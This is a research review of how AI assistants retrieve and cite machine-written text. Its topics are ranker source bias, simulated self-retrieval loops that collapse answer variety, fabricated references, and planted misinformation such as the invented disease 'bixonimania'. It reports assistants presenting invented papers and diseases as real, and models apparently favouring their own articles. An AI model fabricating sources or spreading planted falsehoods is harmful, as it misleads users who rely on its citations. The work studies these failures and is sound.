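The detector may also have missed a lot of AI-written text. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but it did not flag 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing low-quality AI content. Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't confirm that AI had written all 105, and they treat their 16% figure as a lower bound.

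Even at 10%, ChatGPT's share is about a quarter of what Druck and Smith found. The "Mixed" label probably explains little of the difference, since GPTZero gave it to only 6.4% of the new articles in Graphite's study. The subject matter seems more important, so no single percentage describes what AI assistants cite. Government websites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most cited sites in the Northwestern audit, and governments publish a lot about vaccines and climate but little about the best restaurants.

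The 16% of citations that are machine-written should be compared with the share among the pages the assistant could have chosen for each question. The fact that 16% is lower than the 24% of all web pages does not show that assistants avoid machine-written text. If only 5% of the pages that answer a question about measles are machine-written, a share of 16% would be a strong preference. For a question about air fryers, where machine-written pages may be far more common, the same 16% could mean that the assistant filtered most of them out.

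Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, came closer to this comparison by adjusting for each page's position in the search results. They studied Google's AI Overviews on "Your Money or Your Life" questions, the search industry's name for subjects like health and finance. After the adjustment for position, AI-generated pages still received more citations than human-written ones, mainly because of cited pages that were not among the retrieved results. Google's ordinary ranking therefore can't explain the whole difference.

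Another marketing firm's analysis, Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, found almost no correlation (0.017) between the share of AI text on a page and the page's position in the list of citations. But the analysis compares only pages that Google had already cited, so it can't show whether AI text helps a page get cited. Machine-written pages may also differ from human ones in age, layout or directness, and any of these could affect citations. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers need to compare human-written and machine-written versions of the same content.

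### Source bias

In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that rankers based on neural networks place machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this *source bias*. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing what they said, then combined both versions in one collection and checked which the rankers placed higher.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result. For example, they tested a ranker called ANCE on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with passages that bear on them. ANCE put a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of claims and a relevant machine rewrite first for 24.7%. The study measures the preference by dividing the difference between these figures by their average:

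preference = (H − M) / ((H + M)/2)

H is the figure for human-written text and M is the figure for machine-written text, so ANCE scores −47%. A negative score means that the ranker favours machine-written text. All four rankers in this part of the study had negative scores on both SciFact and Natural Questions.

But all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl suspected that this training was the cause, so they took rankers that had not been trained on such labels and compared them with versions trained on MS MARCO.

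| Ranker | SciFact, before training | SciFact, after | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |

Before this training, Contriever favoured human text on both sets, while E5 favoured human text on one and machine text on the other. Afterwards, both rankers favoured machine text on both sets. The E5 result needs some caution because the researchers' training made the ranker much worse. The share of Natural Questions queries for which it put a relevant passage first fell from 53% to 24%. However, the version of E5 that its developers released after their own training performs well and also favours machine text, by 29.4%.

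Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 rankers on 14 collections. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection, and the preference was statistically significant in 61 of the 70 results. In those results, machine text's share of the top five places, with higher places counting for more, ranged from 50.5% to 67%. The other eight rankers had no common preference. For example, BCE favoured human text on 12 of the 14 collections, while GTE favoured machine text on 13.

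Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight rankers on MS MARCO. Before the training, 16 of their 42 results favoured machine text, and afterwards 38 did. Eight results shifted towards human text, all from rankers that had already favoured machine text. The training therefore seems to pull rankers towards a moderate preference for machine text, which in a few cases weakens the preference they had before.

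The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent. Both trained rankers on MS MARCO and used machine-written passages that Dai and colleagues had prepared. If those passages have some peculiarity that other machine text lacks, it could have affected both results. The machine versions were often shorter, but Huang and colleagues ruled this out as the cause because the preference remained when they lengthened the passages.

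### Why training could cause it

Dai and colleagues suggested that rankers favour machine text because they are built like the language models that write it. Another proposal is that rankers favour predictable (low-perplexity) text, which language models tend to write because they choose likely words. Neither proposal explains why the same ranker would favour human text before training on MS MARCO and machine text afterwards.

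Ideally, this training teaches the ranker to match passages to queries. But if the relevant passages also tend to be better written than the others, the ranker can improve its results by scoring smooth writing highly, whatever the query. A machine-written passage would then get a higher score for its style.

MS MARCO has this flaw, according to Huang and colleagues. The passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. In embedding space, the shift from other passages to relevant ones also points in a similar direction to the shift from human text to machine text.

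Predictability can explain only a small part of the bias. Across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, its correlation with the rankers' scores was between 0.02 and 0.03. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the rankers' own internal representations, it agreed with relevance about as often as chance. Some broader quality of style may matter more. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) reports that rankers trained on MS MARCO give high scores to clean, objective, educational text and low scores to text that is badly formatted, disjointed or commercial.

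If the training data causes the bias, developers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples in which the relevant and irrelevant passages were more alike in style, and also by removing the style-related part of the embeddings at search time. But when Xion and Nejdl trained rankers on machine-written passages, the rankers came to strongly favour machine text, so a developer whose training data fills up with such text could strengthen the bias without noticing.

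### When most of the pool is machine-written

Source bias experiments usually give a ranker one machine-written version of each human passage. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as machine-written pages come to outnumber the originals. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each from a Google search. They then added one machine-written page per query in each of 20 rounds, so that 20 of the final 30 pages per query, or 67%, were machine-written.

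The experiment used two kinds of page, both written by a small model called GPT-5-nano. For the first kind, the model acted as a search marketing specialist. It combined several of the original pages into one article and worked in their rarer keywords. For the second kind, it wrote a clickbait article without using the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

Two rankers, BM25 (a standard formula for keyword search) and GPT-5-nano itself, each chose the top ten pages for every query. The figures below are the share of those pages that were machine-written.

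| Machine-written share of all pages | Marketing pages, BM25 | Marketing pages, GPT-5-nano | Misleading pages, BM25 | Misleading pages, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 14.0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 24.3% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 0.09% |

A ranker that ignored who wrote a page would have matched the left-hand column on average. Both rankers went well above it with the marketing pages. When there were ten pages of each type, BM25 put about seven machine-written pages and three originals in its top ten.

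At least for BM25, this differs from the source bias that Dai and colleagues described. BM25 has no neural network, so it can't have learned to favour a smooth style. It ranks text by matching words, and GPT-5-nano had instructions to include the right ones. A human marketer with the same instructions might have done just as well.

GPT-5-nano also wrote the misleading pages, yet both rankers placed them far below their share of the pool. Here too, the pages' content and wording evidently mattered much more than whether a machine had written them.

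Yu and colleagues conclude that rankers based on language models resist misleading content better than BM25 does. Their results support this for the pages they tested, but GPT-5-nano may have rejected those pages because they were clickbait or answered the query poorly, rather than because they were false. A plainly written article about the bridge with one wrong date would be a harder test. BM25's 19% also overstates how much false material got through, because GPT-5-mini, a larger model, classified 38% of the misleading pages as still containing the correct answer. If that proportion also held in the search results, wrong pages would have filled about 12% of the top ten places.

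### Steady accuracy from fewer origins

GPT-5-nano also answered the queries using the pages that each ranker selected. Adding many marketing pages hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model ranker. By the end, 82 to 87% of the citations in its answers pointed to machine-written pages.

Accuracy held up because the marketing pages were mostly accurate. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the pages from Google. A page that merges several others has more chances to include the answer. An assistant that rejected every machine-written page in this experiment would have lost its more accurate sources. Human-written and machine-written pages can both be wrong, and a detector estimates only who wrote a page, not whether its claims are true.

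Even so, the marketing pages contained no new research. They all came from the same ten originals, so a query with 30 pages still had at most ten original sources. Only about two of the ten pages that the assistant read were originals.

Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this loss as long as the originals are right. Suppose ten pages give the correct date for the bridge, and one of them also names the wrong architect. The other nine don't name an architect, so a search for the architect returns one page with the wrong name. Now suppose a machine writes 20 more pages, each from five of the ten originals, and copies every detail. About half of the new pages will name the wrong architect. If eight of them reach the top ten, the assistant will retrieve about four pages that agree on the wrong name. Its answer about the date will be as accurate as before, so a test limited to the date would not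 detect the problem.

Yu and colleagues describe their result as a collapse in the diversity of sources, but they measured the share of machine-written pages, not the number of original sources behind them. The marketing pages may have preserved most of what the originals contained, and may even have given an assistant information from originals that no longer made the top ten. But the assistant can no longer tell how many of the originals support a claim.

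The misleading pages had a less certain effect on accuracy. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the pollution. But accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% with the language model ranker, which let almost no misleading pages through, so some of the fall may be chance. At most 0.5% of the citations in the answers pointed to a misleading page.

In both versions of the experiment, the number of machine-written pages grew on a fixed schedule, and none of the pages drew on the assistant's answers. Errors therefore could not build up from one round to the next, as they might if a model retrieved and cited its own writing.

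## Simulations of AI systems that retrieve their own output

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a loop in which errors can build up over repeated rounds. The researchers started with 800 factual questions with known answers and a store of human-written documents. Five language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-13B, first answered every question from memory in about 100 words, and the researchers added these 4,000 texts to the store. In each of ten later rounds, a search method fetched five texts per question, the models wrote new texts using those and their own knowledge, and the researchers added these new texts, but no new human writing, to the store.

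The researchers scored retrieval by the share of questions for which at least one of the five fetched texts contained the right answer. The first machine-written texts usually raised this score. With keyword search on a set of trivia questions, for example, it rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. The score then fell over the ten rounds, by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions. The accuracy of the models' own answers hardly changed.

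The retrieval score fell without a drop in accuracy because the models were already getting the affected questions wrong. On those questions, their texts filled the top of the search results and pushed out human documents that had the right answer. When the models got a question right, they added more correct texts, but the retrieval score already counted that question as a success. By the tenth round, the retrieved texts almost always contained the right answer if the models had answered correctly, and almost never did if they hadn't. Fewer than 1% of questions still switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

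Accuracy stayed steady, but wrong answers became harder to correct. In the early rounds, a user who distrusted a wrong answer could often have found the right one among the five texts. By the tenth round, the user would almost never have found it there, and if the texts repeated the models' mistake, checking them would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

By the end, human documents made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The design made this likely, because the store by then held about 50 machine-written texts for each question, enough to fill all 50 places. The first round is more informative because there were only five such texts per question. On Natural Questions, these made up 81% of the top five results with one embedding-based method and 34% with keyword search.

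Later experiments suggest this takeover is less automatic, because a ranker's preference for machine text seems to depend on how the ranker was trained and, as Yu and colleagues found with clickbait, on the kind of page. But better models may not prevent it. When Chen and colleagues repeated their simulation with keyword search and mostly larger models in later rounds, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, but the share of human-written text in the top five results still fell from 77.7% to 5.8%.

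### Planting a wrong answer

In another version, Chen and colleagues planted errors rather than relying on the models' own mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated a plausible wrong answer to each question, and the five models wrote texts supporting it, which replaced the texts they had written from memory. The models didn't always follow this instruction, and on Natural Questions only about 59% of the planted texts supported the wrong answer.

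Nobody planted any more wrong answers after that, but they persisted through all ten rounds. On two of the four question sets, the models gave the planted answer more often than the right one. The share of right answers rose slowly, possibly because the models had learned some of them in training or had retrieved correct human-written documents in the early rounds. Keyword search limited the damage better than the embedding-based methods did.

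This shows that an error can survive in a loop without anyone reintroducing it. But five texts with the same wrong answer are a concentrated attack, and a single blogger's wrong date for the bridge would start with much less support.

### When answers stop varying

Druck and Smith studied a similar loop with newer models, but measured how varied the answers were instead of whether they were right. A model can answer the same question differently each time. When they asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on Twitch were, it named Kai Cenat every time, xQc five times and Squeezie twice.

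Each of their simulations repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question ten times using a set of references. At the start, these are pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for that question.
2. The same model expands one or more of its answers into an online article, with instructions not to change the answer. The article is a *self-authored reference*.
3. The new article replaces an original reference or joins a pool of them, and the next round begins.

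The paper has three designs, which differ in the last step:

- *Replace All* swaps every reference for a self-authored one after each round, for ten rounds.
- *Replace One* swaps one original per round and runs for 20 rounds, so the last original is gone by round 10.
- *Search* keeps the originals and adds one article per round to the pool, for up to 30 rounds. A search step then picks the ten passages that best match the question.

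In the paper, "entity" questions, such as the one about streamers, ask for a comparison. An entity question has collapsed when all ten answers in a round name exactly the same items. The other questions are "editorial", such as how to improve a personal brand, and their answers have no list of items to compare. For these, GPT-5.2 judges ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the question has collapsed if both answers in every judged pair say essentially the same thing. This test is slightly lenient, because ten random pairs will miss a single differing answer about 8% of the time.

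The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed before and after the simulations with GPT-5.2 Chat. Each design used the same 101 entity questions and 57 editorial questions.

| Design | Entity, start | Entity, end | Editorial, start | Editorial, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |

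Of the paper's 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. That total combines the three designs, of which Search is the most realistic. In Search's 1,002 simulations, about 8% of questions had collapsed at the start and 75% at the end. Collapse also occurred with models from companies other than OpenAI. In Replace One, 92% of entity questions collapsed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% with Gemini 3 Pro.

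A single self-authored article was enough to start the process. In Replace One, the share of collapsed entity questions rose from 3% to 22.8% after one such article replaced one of the five to ten originals. In Replace All, which replaced all the originals at once, the share rose to 28.7%, only six more questions out of 101. Small differences like this may be due to chance. Before any replacement, both simulations had the same editorial questions and references, yet 17 of the 57 questions counted as collapsed in one and 12 in the other.

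As a control, Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding any self-authored articles. They report that the answers didn't collapse and varied only as much as expected from random sampling, though they give no figures. Repeating the rounds therefore isn't enough to cause collapse. But the control doesn't show whether the article has to come from the same model or any new article with a complete answer would have the same effect.

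### Why one article has so much influence

The models cited their own articles far more often than the other references. In the second round of Replace One, Druck and Smith found citation rates of 38.9% for the models' own articles, 9.4% for originals that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written originals. Machine authorship alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

The self-authored articles might simply have been better, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Using a language model as the judge makes sense here because the scores should reflect how good the references look to a model choosing among them. The self-authored articles scored higher on most qualities, with the largest lead, 1.23 points, for answering the question directly.

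Quality explained only part of the gap. Among the 193 references with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for originals. After adjusting for all eight scores, the researchers estimated that self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate. They suspect that models favour their own writing, but they can't tell whether the cause is its style or its content.

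A model could also cite its own article most often without having any such preference. The model wrote the article from an answer that drew on the original references, so the article partly summarizes them. It will probably contain most of the model's answer in the next round, while each original reference covers only part of that answer. The quality scores don't measure this overlap.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found little sign that models prefer their own text when the content is the same. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 paraphrase human passages, then gave each model two passages with the same correct answer and asked which one it had used. Neither model consistently picked its own. When the human passage was true and the model's own was false, the models took their answer from the true one in 67 to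 81% of cases.

However, they also found that when both passages were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own about 63 to 64% of the time on Natural Questions. In a small test, GPT-3.5 preferred passages that a model had written directly from a question and its answer, choosing them 86% of the time on one question set and 75% on the other. LLaMA-2 had no consistent preference for such passages. Druck and Smith's articles are more like these passages than like paraphrases, because the model wrote them to answer one particular question.

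A useful next test, which Druck and Smith mention as future work, would be to give one model articles written by another. If those articles have the same effect, assistants could narrow one another's answers, and excluding its own writing wouldn't help an assistant much.

Collapse may occur even without self-preference. In the same paper, answers generally mentioned an item more often than the references did, and the rate of mention levelled off once about five of the ten references named the item. An item in half of the references can therefore appear in about as many answers as an item in all of them. If people turn those answers into new pages, the item will become even more common, much as the majority date did in the earlier illustration.

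### Loss of variety and the spread of error

Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because ten good answers to such a question should agree from the start. Their 79.6% therefore measures lost variety rather than how often errors spread, since a list of the best streamers, for example, can become narrower without becoming false.

Even so, the final agreement is little evidence that the items deserve to be on the list. When the researchers ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers survived each time. In another simulation, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten initial answers about the best video games and in none by round 10. Across the entity questions, about 7 to 10% of the items found in every initial answer had dropped out by the end. Someone who asks an assistant the same question several times and always gets the same list might conclude that the list is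 reliable, even though chance in the early rounds helped determine what was on it.

The simulations also favour collapse in some ways. They add no new human writing, although the earlier illustration suggests that even a small supply of independent pages can reverse the growth of an error. Every new article answers exactly the question that the model will be asked again. By the end of a full run of Search, the pool contains almost 30 of these articles, which is more like an obscure subject with few other pages than a popular one with thousands.

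In the larger experiments, a simulation stopped if the sampled pairs of answers all matched for four rounds in a row, so the experiments would have missed any later return of variety. Answers were somewhat less likely to collapse when the initial answers to a question were longer and named more items.

Some of the questions came from the prompt-tracking tool of Graphite, the search marketing firm where both researchers work. They also ran 68 experiments while developing the method, which gave them many chances to find settings that produced a striking result. But they report rejecting several choices that sped up collapse, such as using smaller models and raw answers instead of articles, and they published their data. They don't claim that collapse is already happening in commercial systems.

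*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) is better suited to studying errors. It has 12 factual targets, ten from fact-checking datasets and two about NASA events. The researchers create a false version of each by changing a value or reversing the statement. Models then write articles over five rounds, receiving earlier articles as input. The design can distinguish articles that repeat the false version from those that report it as disputed or give the correct account. Because the models receive the texts directly, the experiment leaves out the search step that would determine whether an article was retrieved at all. Twelve targets are also too few to estimate how often errors survive in general.

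### Several models and one store

On the web, assistants can retrieve each other's writing as well as their own. The five models in *Spiral of Silence* shared a store, but *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models with a shared store become more alike. The study used small models from Meta (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). The store began with 20 posts about cryptocurrency, seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the store and wrote 40 one-sentence answers to the same question about the future of Bitcoin. One answer from each model then joined the store. By the end, about 90% of the posts were machine-written.

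The researchers compared the models by averaging the embeddings of each model's 40 answers and measuring the distances between the averages. The combined distance fell from over 20 to around 5. Early on, one model expected a stable price of around $30,000, another wrote about adoption by large companies, and the third mentioned regulation and new digital currencies. By round 60, all three predicted growing adoption, listed almost the same causes, and warned of volatility and security concerns. Each model's 40 answers had also become nearly identical to one another.

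The researchers also proved a version of this result for simple statistical models. Each model is a mixture of the same fixed bell curves but gives them different weights. In every round, the models adjust their weights to fit a sample from the shared store. If a model reads k samples, the expected gap between two models' weights shrinks roughly like this:

new gap ≈ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × old gap

For large k, about 37% of the gap remains after each round. The gap shrinks because all the models move towards the same average, whatever that average is. The proof assumes that the store starts empty, so it doesn't show how well a store that started with human writing would preserve the differences.

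The experiment with real language models is also limited because it covers one question and selects posts at random instead of by search. The models read more posts as the store grew, from 10 at the start to about 100 by the end. Larger random samples resemble each other more, so some of the convergence might have happened even if people had written every post.

Wang and colleagues describe the convergence as neither good nor bad in itself, but it is a problem for someone using the models to check each other. A user who got nearly the same prediction from three companies' models might take it for independent agreement, even though all three had drawn on the same posts and each other's answers.

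### Filtering and diversifying

Druck and Smith suggest that search systems could filter out AI-generated pages or choose more varied results, but they didn't test either remedy. Detectors miss some machine-written text, especially if someone has disguised it, and a single self-authored article can be enough to start a collapse. If a detector misses 5% of such articles and its misses are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten articles will get through.

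Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would miss some content that comes from a model. For example, a journalist might ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write an article about them without further help. The detector would classify the article as human-written, even though ChatGPT chose the films.

Chen and colleagues tested both remedies in their factual simulation. When a detector removed texts it classed as machine-written, over 30% of the top five results on Natural Questions were still human-written after ten rounds. But answers became less accurate on all four question sets, and the score on the trivia questions fell by more than 14%. The researchers suspect that the detector also discarded useful human texts. Removing accurate machine-written texts could also have lowered the score.

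To diversify the results, a program measured how many three-word sequences the top five texts shared. If the overlap was too high, it dropped the text that contributed most and brought in the next one from the ranking. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, but only a few human-written texts remained among the top results. One likely reason is that the program compared only wording. Both remedies slowed but did not stop the loss of human-written texts.

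Yu and colleagues propose acting before a page enters the index. A system could flag fluent pages that name few sources, or record which pages drew on which others. They haven't tested these ideas. Flagging pages with few sources could miss a page that names many sources that all share one origin.

Diversifying can also do harm when the sources agree for good reason. Druck and Smith point out that a lack of variety sometimes reflects real consensus, and that it can be hard to tell when it does. If ten historians have each checked separate records and dated the bridge to 1849, a program that selects for variety might bring in a page with the wrong date, 1894. The same program might help if all ten pages came from one assistant's answer, by bringing in the only page with independent evidence.

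## Recorded cases and safeguards on the open web

In a simulation, researchers can record every step of an information loop because they control what goes into the store. On the web, an assistant may give a wrong answer in a private chat, and the person who publishes it may not mention the assistant. Researchers usually see only some of the steps and have to guess the others, and each of these four cases has at least one such gap.

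| Case | Machine error | Publication | Retrieval by an AI system | Repetition by an AI system | Renewed publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to papers that don't exist | Likely for many recent ones | Yes | Yes, in one informal test | Yes, in the same test | Yes, but the route is unclear |
| The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" | Probably, in scanning or translation | Yes | Not shown | Yes, from training | Yes, but the route is unclear |
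| "Bixonimania", an invented disease | No, people planted it | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, in one paper |
| Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

### Papers that nobody wrote

When someone asks a language model for references, it may combine a real researcher's name, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. If a scientist copies the reference into a bibliography, the error is published with the scientist's paper. Because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, such errors are unusually easy to count.

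Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A title may be missing because the work is obscure or the title is misspelled, rather than because a model invented the paper. The researchers therefore counted only the increase in missing titles over the level before language models came into wide use.

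By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. The method can't identify which individual references a model invented. But on arXiv, fields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had more missing references, with a correlation of 0.44.

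*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found far fewer fabricated references. In 2023, one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained at least one, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The 0.27% rate for PubMed Central means about one non-existent reference for every seven papers, since the papers average 51 references each. Papers with several fabricated references can't explain the gap, because at the audit's 2025 rate each affected paper would need more than 60.

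The *Lancet* team verified only references with a digital identifier, which an invented paper may not have, so its count is probably too low. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if authors now cite more real works that the databases don't cover. Both teams found that the problem is growing quickly. Their agreement is better evidence because their methods differ, but both relied partly on the databases OpenAlex and Google Scholar, so gaps in those databases could affect both results.

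Even researchers who study language models publish such references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Half came from EMNLP 2025 alone.

A false reference keeps the loop going only if it leads someone else to cite it. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Tay (2025), examines one that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. The reference credits two real researchers, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, with an article that Williamson never wrote. He traced the reference's spread in a post that Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* summarises.

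Google Scholar can make fake references look more credible. When it can't find a work listed in a bibliography, it may create a bare entry from the reference and count the papers that cite it. Readers can easily mistake this entry for proof that the work exists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the fake article, it said the article was real and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised that the article was fake by finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answer depended on the wording of the prompt.

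This test shows an assistant retrieving and repeating a false reference, but not where the reference came from. Some of the papers that cite it carry the dates 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have made the original mistake. (Tay points out that these papers are of very poor quality and the dates may be wrong too.)

Some of the 43 citations may have arisen independently. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper that explains the same reference as a predictable combination of real names, journals and keywords. Several models could have produced it separately. In that case, some of its apparent spread would come from errors that models share rather than from a loop.

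False references also tend to name well-known researchers. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the names in them to real people, who had published 68.8% more than the authors in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers. If models suggested those too, they could be narrowing what people read by concentrating attention on papers that are already famous, even when the references are real.

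### Checking references before publication

Moderators, editors and reviewers usually don't stop false references from being published. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check bibliographies. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the journal versions.

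People may overestimate how carefully they check references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 87% of researchers claimed they always verify references from AI. But 42% copied ready-made reference data without checking it, and 77% of reviewers didn't check references thoroughly.

Software can check references faster. Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on three documents with 104 references. The 33 bad references included real works with wrong details and works the researchers couldn't verify at all.

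| Program | Bad references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Almost a third of the references in this test were bad, which is far more than in most papers. If only 1% of 10,000 references were bad, then at the rates in the table RefChecker would catch 97 of the 100 bad ones but would also flag about 5,000 real ones, so only one warning in 53 would be right. The true rates may be quite different because the test covered only three documents, but someone would still have to check the warnings by hand.

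*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 fabricated references in computing education research, confirmed from 464 candidates in a deliberately cautious manual check. At one annual conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

A false reference can also become harder to detect as more papers repeat it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This rule avoids counting real works as false when the databases have missed them, but it could also accept the nonexistent article attributed to Williamson. The main estimate may therefore leave out the most widely repeated false references. In a separate check, the researchers found a growing number of titles that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

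An AI research tool can avoid inventing references if the language model never writes them. In a method Tay describes, each stored passage has its own code, and the model cites a passage by writing only that code. Ordinary software then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved passage and fills in the reference from a database. This virtually eliminates invented references, but the model can still cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support.

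The method needs a database of known works, and searching the open web doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute. In the tests for *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their references, and online search had no consistent effect on the rate.

### A microscope that doesn't exist

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph tiny structures. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, but Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri found it in 22 papers on Google Scholar (*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, 2025).

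The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two plausible origins. Software used to digitise two articles from the 1950s read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. The phrase could also come from a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used "vegetative" in English where they meant "scanning".

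To find out whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

Tay doubts that a false reference would appear often enough in training data for a model to reproduce it. The microscopy test suggests that a rare error can survive training, at least if the prompt resembles the text that originally surrounded the error. But the test doesn't show how often a model would produce the phrase when a scientist wanted help describing an experiment.

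The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3, so it can't be the source of the phrase in them. Some later authors may have got the phrase from a language model, but others could have copied it or made the same translation error. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that most of the papers one investigator found had authors from Iran, which is consistent with either a translation error or copying within a group. The case therefore shows that an error reached both journals and models, but not that a model passed it back to a journal.

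An error this odd is easy to search for. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that scans 130 million articles every week for suspicious wording, now looks for it. But it can find only errors that someone has already noticed, and an equally wrong but ordinary phrase would attract no attention. If developers removed every text containing the phrase from a model's training data, they would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

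Finding the phrase doesn't guarantee a correction either. Springer Nature retracted one of the papers in 2024, citing several other problems as well. Elsevier first defended the wording in another paper as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose from bacteria. Snoswell and colleagues report that it eventually issued a correction.

### An invented disease

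A false medical claim that researchers planted on purpose came closer to completing the loop. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two fake preprints about an invented disease called bixonimania. The supposed lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The preprints also mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, but Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity still described the disease as real, according to Futurism. ChatGPT described it as probably made up when the journal *Nature* asked, but as real a few days later.

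*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India went on to cite the preprints as genuine in the medical journal *Cureus*. The journal later retracted their paper. This is a clear case of renewed publication, but the researchers may have found the preprints through an AI assistant, an ordinary search or another bibliography. It is also uncertain whether the assistants retrieved the fake pages when they answered or had learned about the disease in training.

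Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she used several sources to make an invented disease seem credible to AI systems. The case can't show whether the apparent agreement mattered, because there was no comparison that used only one source. People who want to mislead have the same reason to spread one claim across many seemingly unrelated sites.

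### Retractions that don't reach the answer

The preprint server has since taken down both fake studies. But when a journal retracts a paper, the text usually stays available, so an AI system has to find out about the retraction and mention it. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay used two retracted papers from 2020 to test whether AI research tools do this.

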